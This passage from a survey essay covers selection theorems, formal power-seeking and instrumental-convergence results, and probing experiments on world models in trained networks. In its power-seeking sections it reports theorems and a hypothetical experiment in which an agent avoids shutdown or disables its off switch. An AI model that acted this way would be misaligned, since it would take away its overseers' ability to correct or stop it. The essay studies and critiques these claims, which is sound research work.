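| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |
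| No memory, but told the domain | 100% | not reported | 0% | 50% |

A *recurrent* network carries an internal state from one step to the next. The agent without memory succeeded less than half the time, which is worse than picking an arm at random and staying in it. It was often still at the fork when time ran out. A recurrent network given the domain reached only 78%, so the other recurrent networks probably fell short because they were hard to train rather than because they lacked information.

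On the first visit to the fork, the classifiers could not identify the domain from any of the four agents that had to discover it, because the corridor gives no clue about the "up" and "down" controls and the agents had nothing to remember yet. ForkWorld therefore illustrates the memory theorem but does not quite meet its conditions. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for the domain it is in, and that policy never needs a second visit to the fork. In at least one domain, an agent that has to guess on its first visit loses at least half as much as a wrong turn loses, and the theorem only covers agents that lose less than that. The theorem did not guarantee the results for later visits, but they are good evidence for the informal idea that agents have to remember what they learn about their domain.

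### Lookup tables and program length

A lookup table can satisfy all the conclusions about memory above. It looks up its answer using the entire history, so it never has to treat two different histories alike. It also needs little working memory, since a record of 100 binary observations takes up only 100 bits. But the table needs an entry for every possible sequence, and there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences of 100 binary observations. No real computer could store that many entries, so even a very generous limit on the length of an agent's program rules the table out.

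However, this count assumes that every sequence can occur. If an environment class contains 1,000 deterministic environments, a deterministic policy can produce at most 1,000 different sequences. A table with at most 100,000 entries can then reproduce its behaviour over 100 steps. A limit on program length therefore excludes tables only when the environments are varied or unpredictable enough.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood 2025) calculates how short a lookup table can be. Suppose a black box contains a program of known length and answers a number of different inputs correctly. If it uses a table, it must store a code for every input and every output. The table is shortest when frequent entries get shorter codes, as common letters do in Morse code. If the table has *m* entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and a string occurs *n* times, each occurrence needs at least log₂(*m*/*n*)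 bits.

In Harwood's example, the box appends a thousand zeros to whatever string it receives, and its program is a million bits long. If all inputs and outputs are different, the table needs *m* log₂ *m* bits, where *m* is the total number of inputs and outputs. This exceeds a million when *m* is about 63,000, so about 31,500 correct answers rule out a table. By the same formula, about 275 million correct answers would rule out a table in a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, if we ignore the code that runs the network.

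The result depends on what counts as a table. A program might calculate the last digit of a number and then look up that digit's square in a ten-entry table. It passes Harwood's test because it answers correctly for infinitely many inputs. Harwood accepts this, because such a program has captured something important about the function. But he agrees with a commenter that excluding tables from every part of a program would make the bound depend on the number of different outputs instead. An agent with only two possible actions has only two outputs, so the bound would be almost useless.

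Another commenter objected that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table, so the distinction hardly matters. Harwood replied that two systems which agree on every training input may still behave differently on new ones, and that knowing their structure helps us predict how. This is a good reason to care about structure, but it calls for a stronger result than his, which he describes as a "very weak" selection theorem. The theorem shows that a program isn't a table but doesn't identify what structure it has instead.

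### The agent structure problem

Researchers who study selection theorems would like to reach the much stronger conclusion that successful agents contain something like a model of the world and a planner that uses it. According to *Agent structure problem*, a short introduction to the subject, Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

Garrabrant did not regard a giant lookup table as a straightforward counterexample, because there are so many possible tables that perhaps only an agent-like process could find a good one. He therefore allowed the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in the history that produced it, or in whatever brought it to our attention. This makes the claim easier to defend but less useful for finding out what is inside a particular system, because if the architecture can be in the optimiser, an agent's success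 implies nothing definite about the agent itself.

Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) discusses a conjecture, first stated by Thomas Kwa, about the internal structure of systems that robustly steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states. The conjecture is that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, and that the probability approaches 1 as the system becomes larger or the selection stronger. Wentworth requires both components to be modular. The search process, for instance, must receive a problem or goal, return a plan, and otherwise be nearly isolated from the rest of the system.

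Wentworth also explains what would count as a solution. Results about behaviour alone do not count, which excludes the standard coherence theorems and the original good regulator theorem. The framework must also allow for hidden states, so results for fully observed environments are not enough. A proof may use any framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof must show that the conjecture fails in all such frameworks. Showing that it fails for arbitrary computer programs in arbitrary environments would not be enough, for example, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary.

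In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes a planner without a separate world model. Imagine a commuter who has to decide when to leave for work and who repeats the following steps:

1. Make several guesses about how the traffic behaves.
2. Check how well each guess fits past journeys.
3. Move the planned departure time slightly in the direction that each guess recommends, with larger moves for guesses that fit better.
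4. Forget the guesses and start again.

Flint argues that this procedure eventually arrives at the same plan as one that first works out the probability of every possible model. But it carries only the departure time from one round to the next, and never stores its overall view of the traffic. The procedure still uses models briefly, but it lacks the lasting, separate component that Wentworth has in mind. Flint acknowledges that the procedure generally needs more computation, and suggests that the most efficient planners might have to keep modelling and planning separate. If so, the conjecture could hold for agents with limited computing time even though it fails for agents in general.

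Flint's other examples show that it is also hard to say which systems the conjecture should cover. A virus can steer a large population towards coughing without planning anything. Adam Jermyn replied that a virus that doesn't evolve is not robust, because immune systems and vaccines will eventually stop it. But a virus that does evolve is part of natural selection, and neither Flint nor Jermyn was sure whether natural selection has a world model.

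Alex Altair has sketched a possible precise version of the claim. We start with a class of policies and a class of environments, run every policy in every environment for *t* steps, and measure each policy's overall performance. We keep only the policies that fall at most δ short of ideal performance and can be described in at most *n* bits. The limit *n* must be large enough to admit at least one real agent, because otherwise there may be no policy that performs well. We also need a measure of agent structure that gives an ideal agent 1 and, presumably, a lookup table 0. Altair hopes to find a function ε(*t*, δ, *n*) such that every remaining policy scores at least 1 − ε on this measure, with ε shrinking towards zero as *t* grows and δ shrinks.

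Such a function would let someone calculate how agent-like a network must be inside from its size, running time and performance alone. But nobody has defined the measure of structure or settled which environments and performance metric to use, so *Agent structure problem* calls the claim a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair accepts that the conjecture may be false, and that some policies with no agent structure may perform perfectly in the limit.

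The existing theorems cover only parts of this conjecture. Nayebi's memory theorem shows that a policy with low regret must distinguish certain histories, and Harwood's bound shows that a short program can't do so with a complete table. Together they allow a short program that updates a few internal variables after each observation and chooses its actions by fixed rules, without ever comparing plans. To prove the conjecture, one would have to show that in a rich enough class of environments, every program of this kind eventually does worse than one that plans.

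## Actions that are optimal for most goals

The theorems about world models and memory show what an agent must know if it does well at given goals. We can also leave the goal open and ask which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent might have. According to Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* thesis, a few things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Several theorems are attempts to make part of this thesis precise.

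### Three rooms and an off switch

Suppose a robot has two possible actions. One switches it off for good. The other takes it into a hall, from which it can go to a kitchen, a library or a workshop and stay there. The robot cares only about where it ends up, and its rewards for the four final states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are reached through the hall, so entering the hall is optimal with probability 3/4.

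We can also reach this figure without a probability distribution. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states. The off state gets the highest reward in six of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18.

The result depends on the robot's discount factor, now written γ, which is higher for a more patient robot. Suppose the hall has a reward too. The robot enters the hall if the off state's reward is below (1 − γ) times the hall's reward plus γ times the best room's reward. If all rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the hall's reward averages 0.5 and the best room's averages 0.75, so the robot enters with probability 0.5 + 0.25γ. This probability is close to 0.75 for a very patient robot (γ near 1), but a robot that considers only the next step (γ = 0) is as likely to switch itself off as to enter the hall.

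### Power and the symmetry condition

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general results of this kind for environments with finitely many states, where the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

The average is over a distribution of reward functions. V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. With uniform rewards, the off state has a power of 1/2, because the robot has to accept whatever reward that state gives. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Power also depends on whether the agent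 can stay in the state it prefers. A very patient agent has a power of 2/3 if it can settle in either of two states, but only 7/12 if it can settle in one and has to leave the other after each visit.

The theorems require a symmetry in the environment. For each policy, we can list how often the agent will visit each state, giving less weight to later visits. These lists are the agent's options. One set of options *contains a copy* of another if we can swap the names of some pairs of states so that every list in the smaller set becomes a list in the larger one. Turner and colleagues derive three main results from this condition:

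- If the options at one state contain a copy of those at another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions.
- Suppose two actions lead to parts of the environment that the agent can't reach in any other way. If the options after one action contain a copy of those after the other, the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.
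- An agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited time tends to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run options, if the larger contains a copy of the smaller and the two do not overlap with the remaining options.

The last result applies to the robot's junction. Swapping "off" with "library" turns "stay off forever" into "stay in the library forever", which is one of the robot's long-run options beyond the hall. Avoiding immediate death in Pac-Man is also optimal for most reward functions on the game's states, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

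"Most" here refers to the ways of permuting a reward function's rewards among the states. The theorem states that, for any reward function, at least as many of these permutations favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. At the junction the count is 18 to 6, but the theorem also allows a tie. It gives every permutation equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice.

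The action that leads to more power is not always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. An action can increase average reward by helping a lot with a few goals, even if it is slightly worse for all the others.

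Wentworth does not count these results as selection theorems in themselves. He suggests they might help supply something like money in environments that have none, so that coherence theorems could apply more widely.

### Decision rules that can be retargeted

The definition of power assumes that the agent can find an optimal policy. By this standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because one available policy is to buy the winning ticket. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this assumption and considers any rule that takes a parameter, such as a list of rewards, and gives the probability of each outcome.

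Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A rule is *n*-retargetable from A to B if there are *n* permutations that meet three conditions:

- Whenever the rule favours A, applying any of the permutations to the parameter makes it favour B.
- The permuted parameters are among those under consideration.
- Different permutations never produce the same parameter.

The theorem is that at least *n* times as many permutations of any parameter favour B as favour A. The proof matches each parameter that favours A with *n* parameters that favour B, and no two parameters that favour A share any of these. At the junction, whenever the off state has the highest reward, we can swap that reward with the kitchen's, the library's or the workshop's. This gives *n* = 3, so at least three quarters of the permutations favour a room.

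The rule does not have to be sensible. A robot that always chooses the final state with the *lowest* reward also ends up in a room for three quarters of the permutations. One that picks a final state at random ends up in a room three quarters of the time, whatever the rewards are. But a robot that always switches itself off is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. In this sense, a robot can "tend to seek power" without valuing its options or planning to survive, because the tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side.

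What the parameter controls also matters. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible actions at the start. Suppose all except climbing down a ladder are fatal. If the parameter assigns a reward to each immediate action, four fifths of the permutations favour a fatal one. If it assigns rewards to final outcomes instead, most permutations favour the ladder, because a living player can reach many more outcomes.

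To apply the theorem to machine learning, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the rule. Its parameter is the reward function used in training, and its outcome is what the trained agent does. The theorem then applies only if permuting the rewards changes what the agent learns to do. DQN, an early method of deep reinforcement learning, explores too little to get out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards can train it to leave. In a simplified version of another of their examples, a better method can find either a key in the first room or a sword further away. If the key is worth more, the trained agent stays in the room, and swapping the two values makes it leave.

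Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a useful method can train agents for many different tasks. This is plausible, but engineers' ability to redirect the agent by permuting the rewards does not imply that they are equally likely to choose each permutation.

### Goals that fit the training data

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to bring the argument closer to trained agents. They consider only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both consistent with the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end.

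Suppose the agent now enters a new situation in which it can either shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar make these assumptions:

- The agent has learned a goal that is equivalent to a reward for each state, and training picks this goal at random from all those that fit.
- From the new situation, the agent can't reach any state that it visited in training.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
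- Rewards are never negative, and the agent is sufficiently patient.

If an agent can reach *n* states to which it can keep returning, and neither these states nor shutdown occurred in training, then at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training data lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, this is 90%. The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the *n* states, which produces a new goal that fits the training data just as well.

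This result is a theorem, and it depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are never negative. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in a state that gives a reward of 0.02 per step is worth 2 in total, which is more than a single shutdown reward of 1. If every further step instead gave a negative reward, shutting down could be the best choice because it would end those penalties.

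The random choice of goal is also a strong assumption. Under it, as with the three-bit strings, behaviour in training does not predict behaviour in a new situation, because training cannot make the new reward for shutdown higher or lower than the other new rewards. A real network that had learned to stop on request in thousands of training situations might well stop in a new one too, depending on how training shapes its goals.

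### Random desires without a bias towards resources

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, but allows it to care about everything that happens, including which action it takes. Each way the world could turn out satisfies those desires to a random degree, independently of the others. In a single choice between any two actions, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, each action is then equally likely to be the rational one.

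When there are three or more actions and desires follow a normal distribution, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action has a certain result, while each of two others leads to one of two results with equal probability. The certain action then has a 37% chance of being the best, and each gamble has a 32% chance. A gamble's expected value is the average of two random values, so it is less often very high or very low than the value of the certain result.

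Gallow also finds two biases when an agent makes a series of choices. One is towards actions that allow more choices later, which agrees with the robot's preference for the hall. The other is towards keeping one's current desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this second bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. An AI that makes itself more intelligent may even leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what its improved version will choose.

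Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. The example of the robot at the junction leaves out these difficulties, since entering the hall is no harder than switching off.

### How to count the outcomes

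Thorstad (2026) shows in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that how we describe the environment can reverse the conclusion. Suppose we replace the robot's off state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the robot does nothing but count sheep, and which it can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, there are 12 final states. With independent rewards, going to Dreamland is optimal with probability 9/12, or 3/4, while switching off was optimal with probability 1/4. If the theorem predicts what agents will do, we could make them harmless by adding a Dreamland to their environment.

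The probability returns to 1/4 if the nine states all have the same reward, and one could argue that any sensible robot would regard them as practically identical. But Thorstad points out that making this argument means giving up the method of counting states. The robot might be equally indifferent between the kitchen, the library and the workshop, and then entering the hall would be optimal only half the time. This is a serious objection to using the theorem for prediction, because to know which states to count separately, we need to know which differences the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

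Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permuted versions of them. Dialling a friend's phone number reaches the friend even though most ways of shuffling its digits would not. Thorstad suggests that the permutations may be meant to represent values the agent could easily have had if its design or training had been slightly different. However, a small change in training seems more likely to shift the rewards of similar states together than to swap the reward for being switched off with the reward for being in the kitchen.

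Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that designers try to choose good reward functions, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be right, but counting permutations can't establish how hard it is to design such a function.

### From open options to power over people

Keeping options open is often harmless. Turner and colleagues say their results also suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because doing so would leave it with fewer options. They conjecture but do not prove that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others.

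Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger premise that many agents would pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Money is useful for most purposes, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Removing people would not necessarily keep an agent's options open either. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

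A defender could reply that small differences in power matter less than the chance to gain almost complete control. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts some truth in the convergence thesis but notes that in many situations no useful measure of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis predicts nothing. It argues that the thesis is more predictive for agents that could gain absolute or near-absolute power. If so, much stronger agents may pursue power either more or less than the behaviour of weaker ones suggests.

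Turner has become more critical of this kind of reasoning and now considers the focus on optimal policies misleading for research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thinks the work on retargetability has a better chance of applying to realistic agents. Turner and Tadepalli had already noted that rewards modify a network during training but don't ensure that it will try to maximise reward in new situations. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner writes that the field of alignment is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas". He mainly criticises counting arguments about deceptive AI, in which people infer what training will probably produce from the number of possible systems of each type.

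### What a test on language models would need

Thorstad describes an informal test of a related claim, that an AI with a badly specified goal will pursue it regardless of the harm. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research, it refused because of the unnecessary harm. This suggests that a language model can interpret a crude instruction in the light of ordinary human values. But the test was a hypothetical conversation with one model, which Thorstad describes as far from the best, so it is weak evidence about what a model would do with real tools.

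A simple shutdown experiment would not test the power-seeking theorems. Suppose researchers give a language model one task and tell it that they will switch it off before it can finish. If the model disables the switch, that is worrying and its developers need to explain it. But staying on is already the better choice for that task, so the result is not evidence about what most goals favour. The model might also have misunderstood which instruction took priority, or imitated a story about a machine that resists being shut down.

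A direct test would keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Researchers could train 24 agents at the robot's junction, one for each way of assigning the four rewards, and count how many enter the hall. If training worked perfectly, 18 would. For a language model, they could instead state the rewards in the instructions. They could then replace the off state with nine sheep-counting states and assign 12 different rewards at random. If the number of outcomes determines the behaviour, about three quarters of the agents should choose to count sheep. A model that had learned to dislike inactivity from human writing should avoid both the off state and the sheep-counting states more often than is optimal for its assigned rewards.

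## Whether trained networks contain the predicted models

The theorems about world models and memory are conditional. If an agent sees its whole environment and does well at enough long goals, one can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. If part of the environment is hidden, a successful agent's memory must differ between histories that call for opposite confident answers. Experiments on trained networks can show whether they meet these conditions, but no experiment can refute a correctly proved theorem. Experiments can also test the broader claim that training a network to perform well gives it a compact model of its environment that it uses for many purposes. The theorems have encouraged this claim but do not prove it.

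### Three ways to look for a model

Suppose a neural network controls the cleaning robot that has to remember a green or red sign. For each input, the network computes a large set of numbers, its *activations*. Researchers can record the activations at the fork on many nights and train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from the activations which sign the robot passed. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information. But a powerful probe may compute part of the answer itself. If the activations only stored a raw camera image, for example, the probe could learn to recognise the sign in it. A useful control is to train the same probe on the activations of a network with random weights.

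A second test is to change the activations. If researchers overwrite the "green" pattern with the "red" one and the robot turns the other way, the information affects its choice. Richens and colleagues warn that this test can become circular as evidence for a world model. Expecting the agent to respond sensibly when someone intervenes on its picture of the world is close to assuming from the start that it has a causal model.

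Researchers can also retrain the network on a new task that depends on the same facts, such as switching on a lamp after green signs. A network whose internal representation is organised around the sign should need few examples. If it needs many, the information may be missing or stored in a form that retraining can't easily use.

Most probes test whether a network's activations encode the current state of the world, whereas the recovery theorems are about how the world changes. For example, finding the positions of the pieces in a chess program's activations does not show that the activations also encode the rules for moving them.

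### Board positions in Othello

The best-known early evidence comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. A nonlinear probe could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of about 2%, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a flipped disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

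Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, did much worse. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes work well if they detect "the current player's disc" and "the opponent's disc" instead of black and white, the categories the first researchers had chosen. The network therefore did have a simple code for the board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied the third test to Othello. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, retrained networks on a small number of labelled games, and examined how the networks labelled other games. They used two scores. The first measures how consistently a network labels two games that have reached the same board, and the second measures how well it separates games that have reached different boards. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

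A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not led the transformer to base a new task on the board. When Vafa and colleagues retrained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves.

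These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a probe can find the board in the network's activations even if the network relies mainly on a cruder summary when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues also cite work from 2024 that found an Othello network uses a collection of separate rules of thumb rather than one coherent model.

Neither finding bears directly on the recovery theorem, because the Othello network has no goals and chooses no actions that affect an environment. Even the memory theorem requires little of this network, because a transformer receives the complete list of moves at every step, and that list already distinguishes all histories. A recurrent network, which sees each move only once, would be a better test of the memory theorem.

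### Beliefs about a hidden state

Othello has no hidden state once the moves are known. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers only to predict the next symbol in sequences from small random processes whose state the network never sees. If a process has three hidden states, an ideal observer would keep a probability for each. The three probabilities add up to 1, so each possible history corresponds to a point in a triangle, and for some processes the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map from the transformers' activations reproduced this pattern.

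The result is surprising because predicting the next symbol often requires less information than predicting the whole future. Suppose state A always produces 0 and then 1, while state B always produces 0 and then 0. When the process has just entered one of these states, an observer can predict the next symbol perfectly without knowing which state it is, but needs to know the state to predict the symbol after that. Shai and colleagues found that their networks kept such distinctions even where the next-symbol predictions were identical.

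This result fits the idea behind Nayebi's theorems, that an agent which must answer questions about longer futures has to keep the information those answers depend on. But none of those theorems guarantees it for a transformer that can reread its whole input. The processes were tiny and the networks were close to optimal on them, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the ideal observer's probabilities, but not that it usually does so in environments too complicated for a network to master.

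### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without an explicit model or a built-in search procedure. For each square, they trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it.

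The decoded predictions formed routes that the network extended and revised before acting. Bush and colleagues compare this to a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When they wrote a different route into the activations, the network often followed it. These results pass the first two tests. They are stronger evidence for planning than a good score, because a network could solve many puzzles with fixed reactions to familiar layouts.

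The recovery theorem doesn't cover Sokoban. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but a Sokoban player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The network also learned one type of goal rather than a large set of bets. Bush and colleagues found that the network uses its model to plan, which the theorem doesn't imply, but they found routes through a warehouse rather than a full set of transition probabilities.

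### A language model's map of a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose weights anyone can download. The model saw a text drawing of a square grid with walls and had to reach a goal one step at a time. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids (7 × 7 squares) and 79% on the largest (15 × 15). The share also fell from 100% on open grids to 67% on the most maze-like ones.

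A nonlinear probe classified about 76% of the squares correctly on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39% for a linear one. The decoded maps usually included the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they also marked neighbouring squares and recorded walls poorly. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the maps' accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the model's next move became easier to decode. The model may no longer need the whole map once it has selected a move.

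Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's moves fit its decoded maps. About 83% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. At every grid size, the model's moves fit the real grid at least slightly better than the decoded map. A mistaken move can also fit an inaccurate map by chance, so it would be useful to compare the 58% with the figure for randomly distorted maps.

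The second test was less successful. Changing the activations in a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either for the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing them for the text of the grid is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid. The experiment therefore shows that the activations contain information about the maze, but not that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

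Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first five right in 7.3% of cases, compared with an expected 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps, so repeating one direction would also beat it.

The task was also a weak test of the theorems. The model could reread the entire grid before every move, so it did not have to remember a hidden state. The effects of its moves were certain, and knowing what "up" and "left" mean was enough to predict most of them. Reaching one marked square is little evidence that the same model could handle the long sequences of sub-goals in the theorem.

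### Good predictions without the expected mechanism

Two studies led by Keyon Vafa provide evidence against the view that trained networks contain the predicted models. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), he and his colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and found valid routes between most pairs of places. But the street map that best fitted their directions contained many streets that do not exist, and the networks became much less reliable when forced to take detours.

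The incoherent map is consistent with the recovery theorem, even though a network that can reach thousands of destinations has thousands of goals. The theorem requires the agent to do well from whatever position it gets into, including after a wrong turn, and the detours showed that the networks could not. They had learned the routes that taxis usually take, and following those routes does not require knowing the other streets. The study is still a useful warning, because the networks appeared to meet the theorem's requirement until they were tested with detours.

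The study of orbits by Vafa and colleagues is harder to interpret. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in systems it had not seen. If it had learned Newton's laws, it should have been easy to retrain it to output the force on each planet. But it predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly, even after training on 1% of the true values.

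To find out what the network had learned, the researchers retrained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Across five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's, and three did not include distance. When the same search was applied to a comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

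A network can predict orbits without representing forces. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit moves 30 degrees around its star between observations. The next value of each coordinate, measured from the star, is then 1.732 times the latest value minus the one before. From 1 and 0.866, this rule gives 0.5, 0 and so on indefinitely. It contains no masses or law of gravity. Real orbits are ellipses, but Kepler also described those with geometric rules, decades before Newton explained them.

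The force test was also rather demanding. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path, just as heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. In principle, the network could infer the mass from the slight movement of the star. But it received positions in steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and even Jupiter moves the Sun back and forth by only about 0.01 of that distance. The training data therefore contained little information about the planet's mass, which the network later needed to predict the force. This may explain part of the failure, but it doesn't easily explain why most of the formulas left out distance, which the network could observe directly.

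In a separate test, Vafa and colleagues retrained the network on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. This is good evidence against the broader claim that accurate prediction leads a network to learn the underlying mechanism. It doesn't contradict the theorems, because the network had no actions or goals and learned to predict only one step ahead. A network can also recover the law of gravity from orbital data, as one did in earlier work by Lemos and colleagues (2023), which Vafa and colleagues cite, though that network had Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

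### Whether capable networks converge

If performance determined what a network has to represent, different successful networks should represent similar things. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They measured how much the nearest neighbours of each input overlapped between two networks, for example whether both place a photograph of a beagle closest to photographs of other dogs. The overlap was greater among more capable vision networks. It was also greater between vision networks and better language models, when the vision networks received pictures and the language models received the matching captions. But the overlap between language and vision was still low, with a highest score of about 0.16 out of 1.

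Nayebi points to similar findings in neuroscience, where networks trained on general tasks have come to resemble brain areas for vision, hearing, movement, memory and language. He offers his convergence theorem as a possible explanation. The explanation is partial because nobody has established that large networks make no unnecessary distinctions, as the theorem requires, and because the translation it guarantees between two memories need not keep neighbouring states next to each other. Suppose one network codes four depths of water, from shallowest to deepest, as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another codes them as 1, 3, 2 and 4. We can translate perfectly between the two codes, but the two shallowest depths are neighbours only in the first.

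The experiments by Vafa and colleagues provide some evidence against convergence. They trained five types of network on the movements of a walker along a line with five positions. The walker could go left, go right or stay, except that it could not leave the line. After training, every network's preferred next move was legal 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then gave the positions random labels, as they had done with Othello boards:

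| Type of network | Same label for the same position | Different labels for different positions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (RNN) | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| State-space (Mamba) | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| State-space (Mamba-2) | 0.62 | 0.86 |

All five were trained on the same data and made only legal moves, but they generalised in quite different ways. One possible reason is that making legal moves is an easy test. A network only has to distinguish whether the walker is at the left end, at the right end or in between, so it can treat the three middle positions alike at any given moment.

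The type of network clearly matters, but the transformer doesn't always do worst. In Othello it had the highest score for consistency, and the LSTM had the lowest scores on both measures. The transformer can work out the answer afresh from the full history, whereas the other networks have to carry the position forward. This difference may explain why the transformer did worst above, but it doesn't predict the Othello results.

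These networks were small and had a single narrow task, so they are weak evidence about large systems that learn from much of the internet. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because harder and more varied tasks leave fewer ways to succeed. The theorems rest on the same reasoning, since a richer set of tests requires more distinctions. Both sets of results could therefore be right if networks form similar representations of what nearly every task requires and different representations of everything else.

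### Extracting a model from a language-model agent

None of these studies used the recovery theorem's procedure, which ignores activations and calculates transition probabilities from an agent's bets. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that we should not expect a real agent to meet the theorem's condition everywhere. It proves that, for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect deterministic agent that considers only its goal and the current state will do worse than that rate on some sufficiently long goal. Small losses can build up, so an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on each of a series of independent sub-goals achieves 37% of the best possible rate over 100 sub-goals and about 1% over 460.

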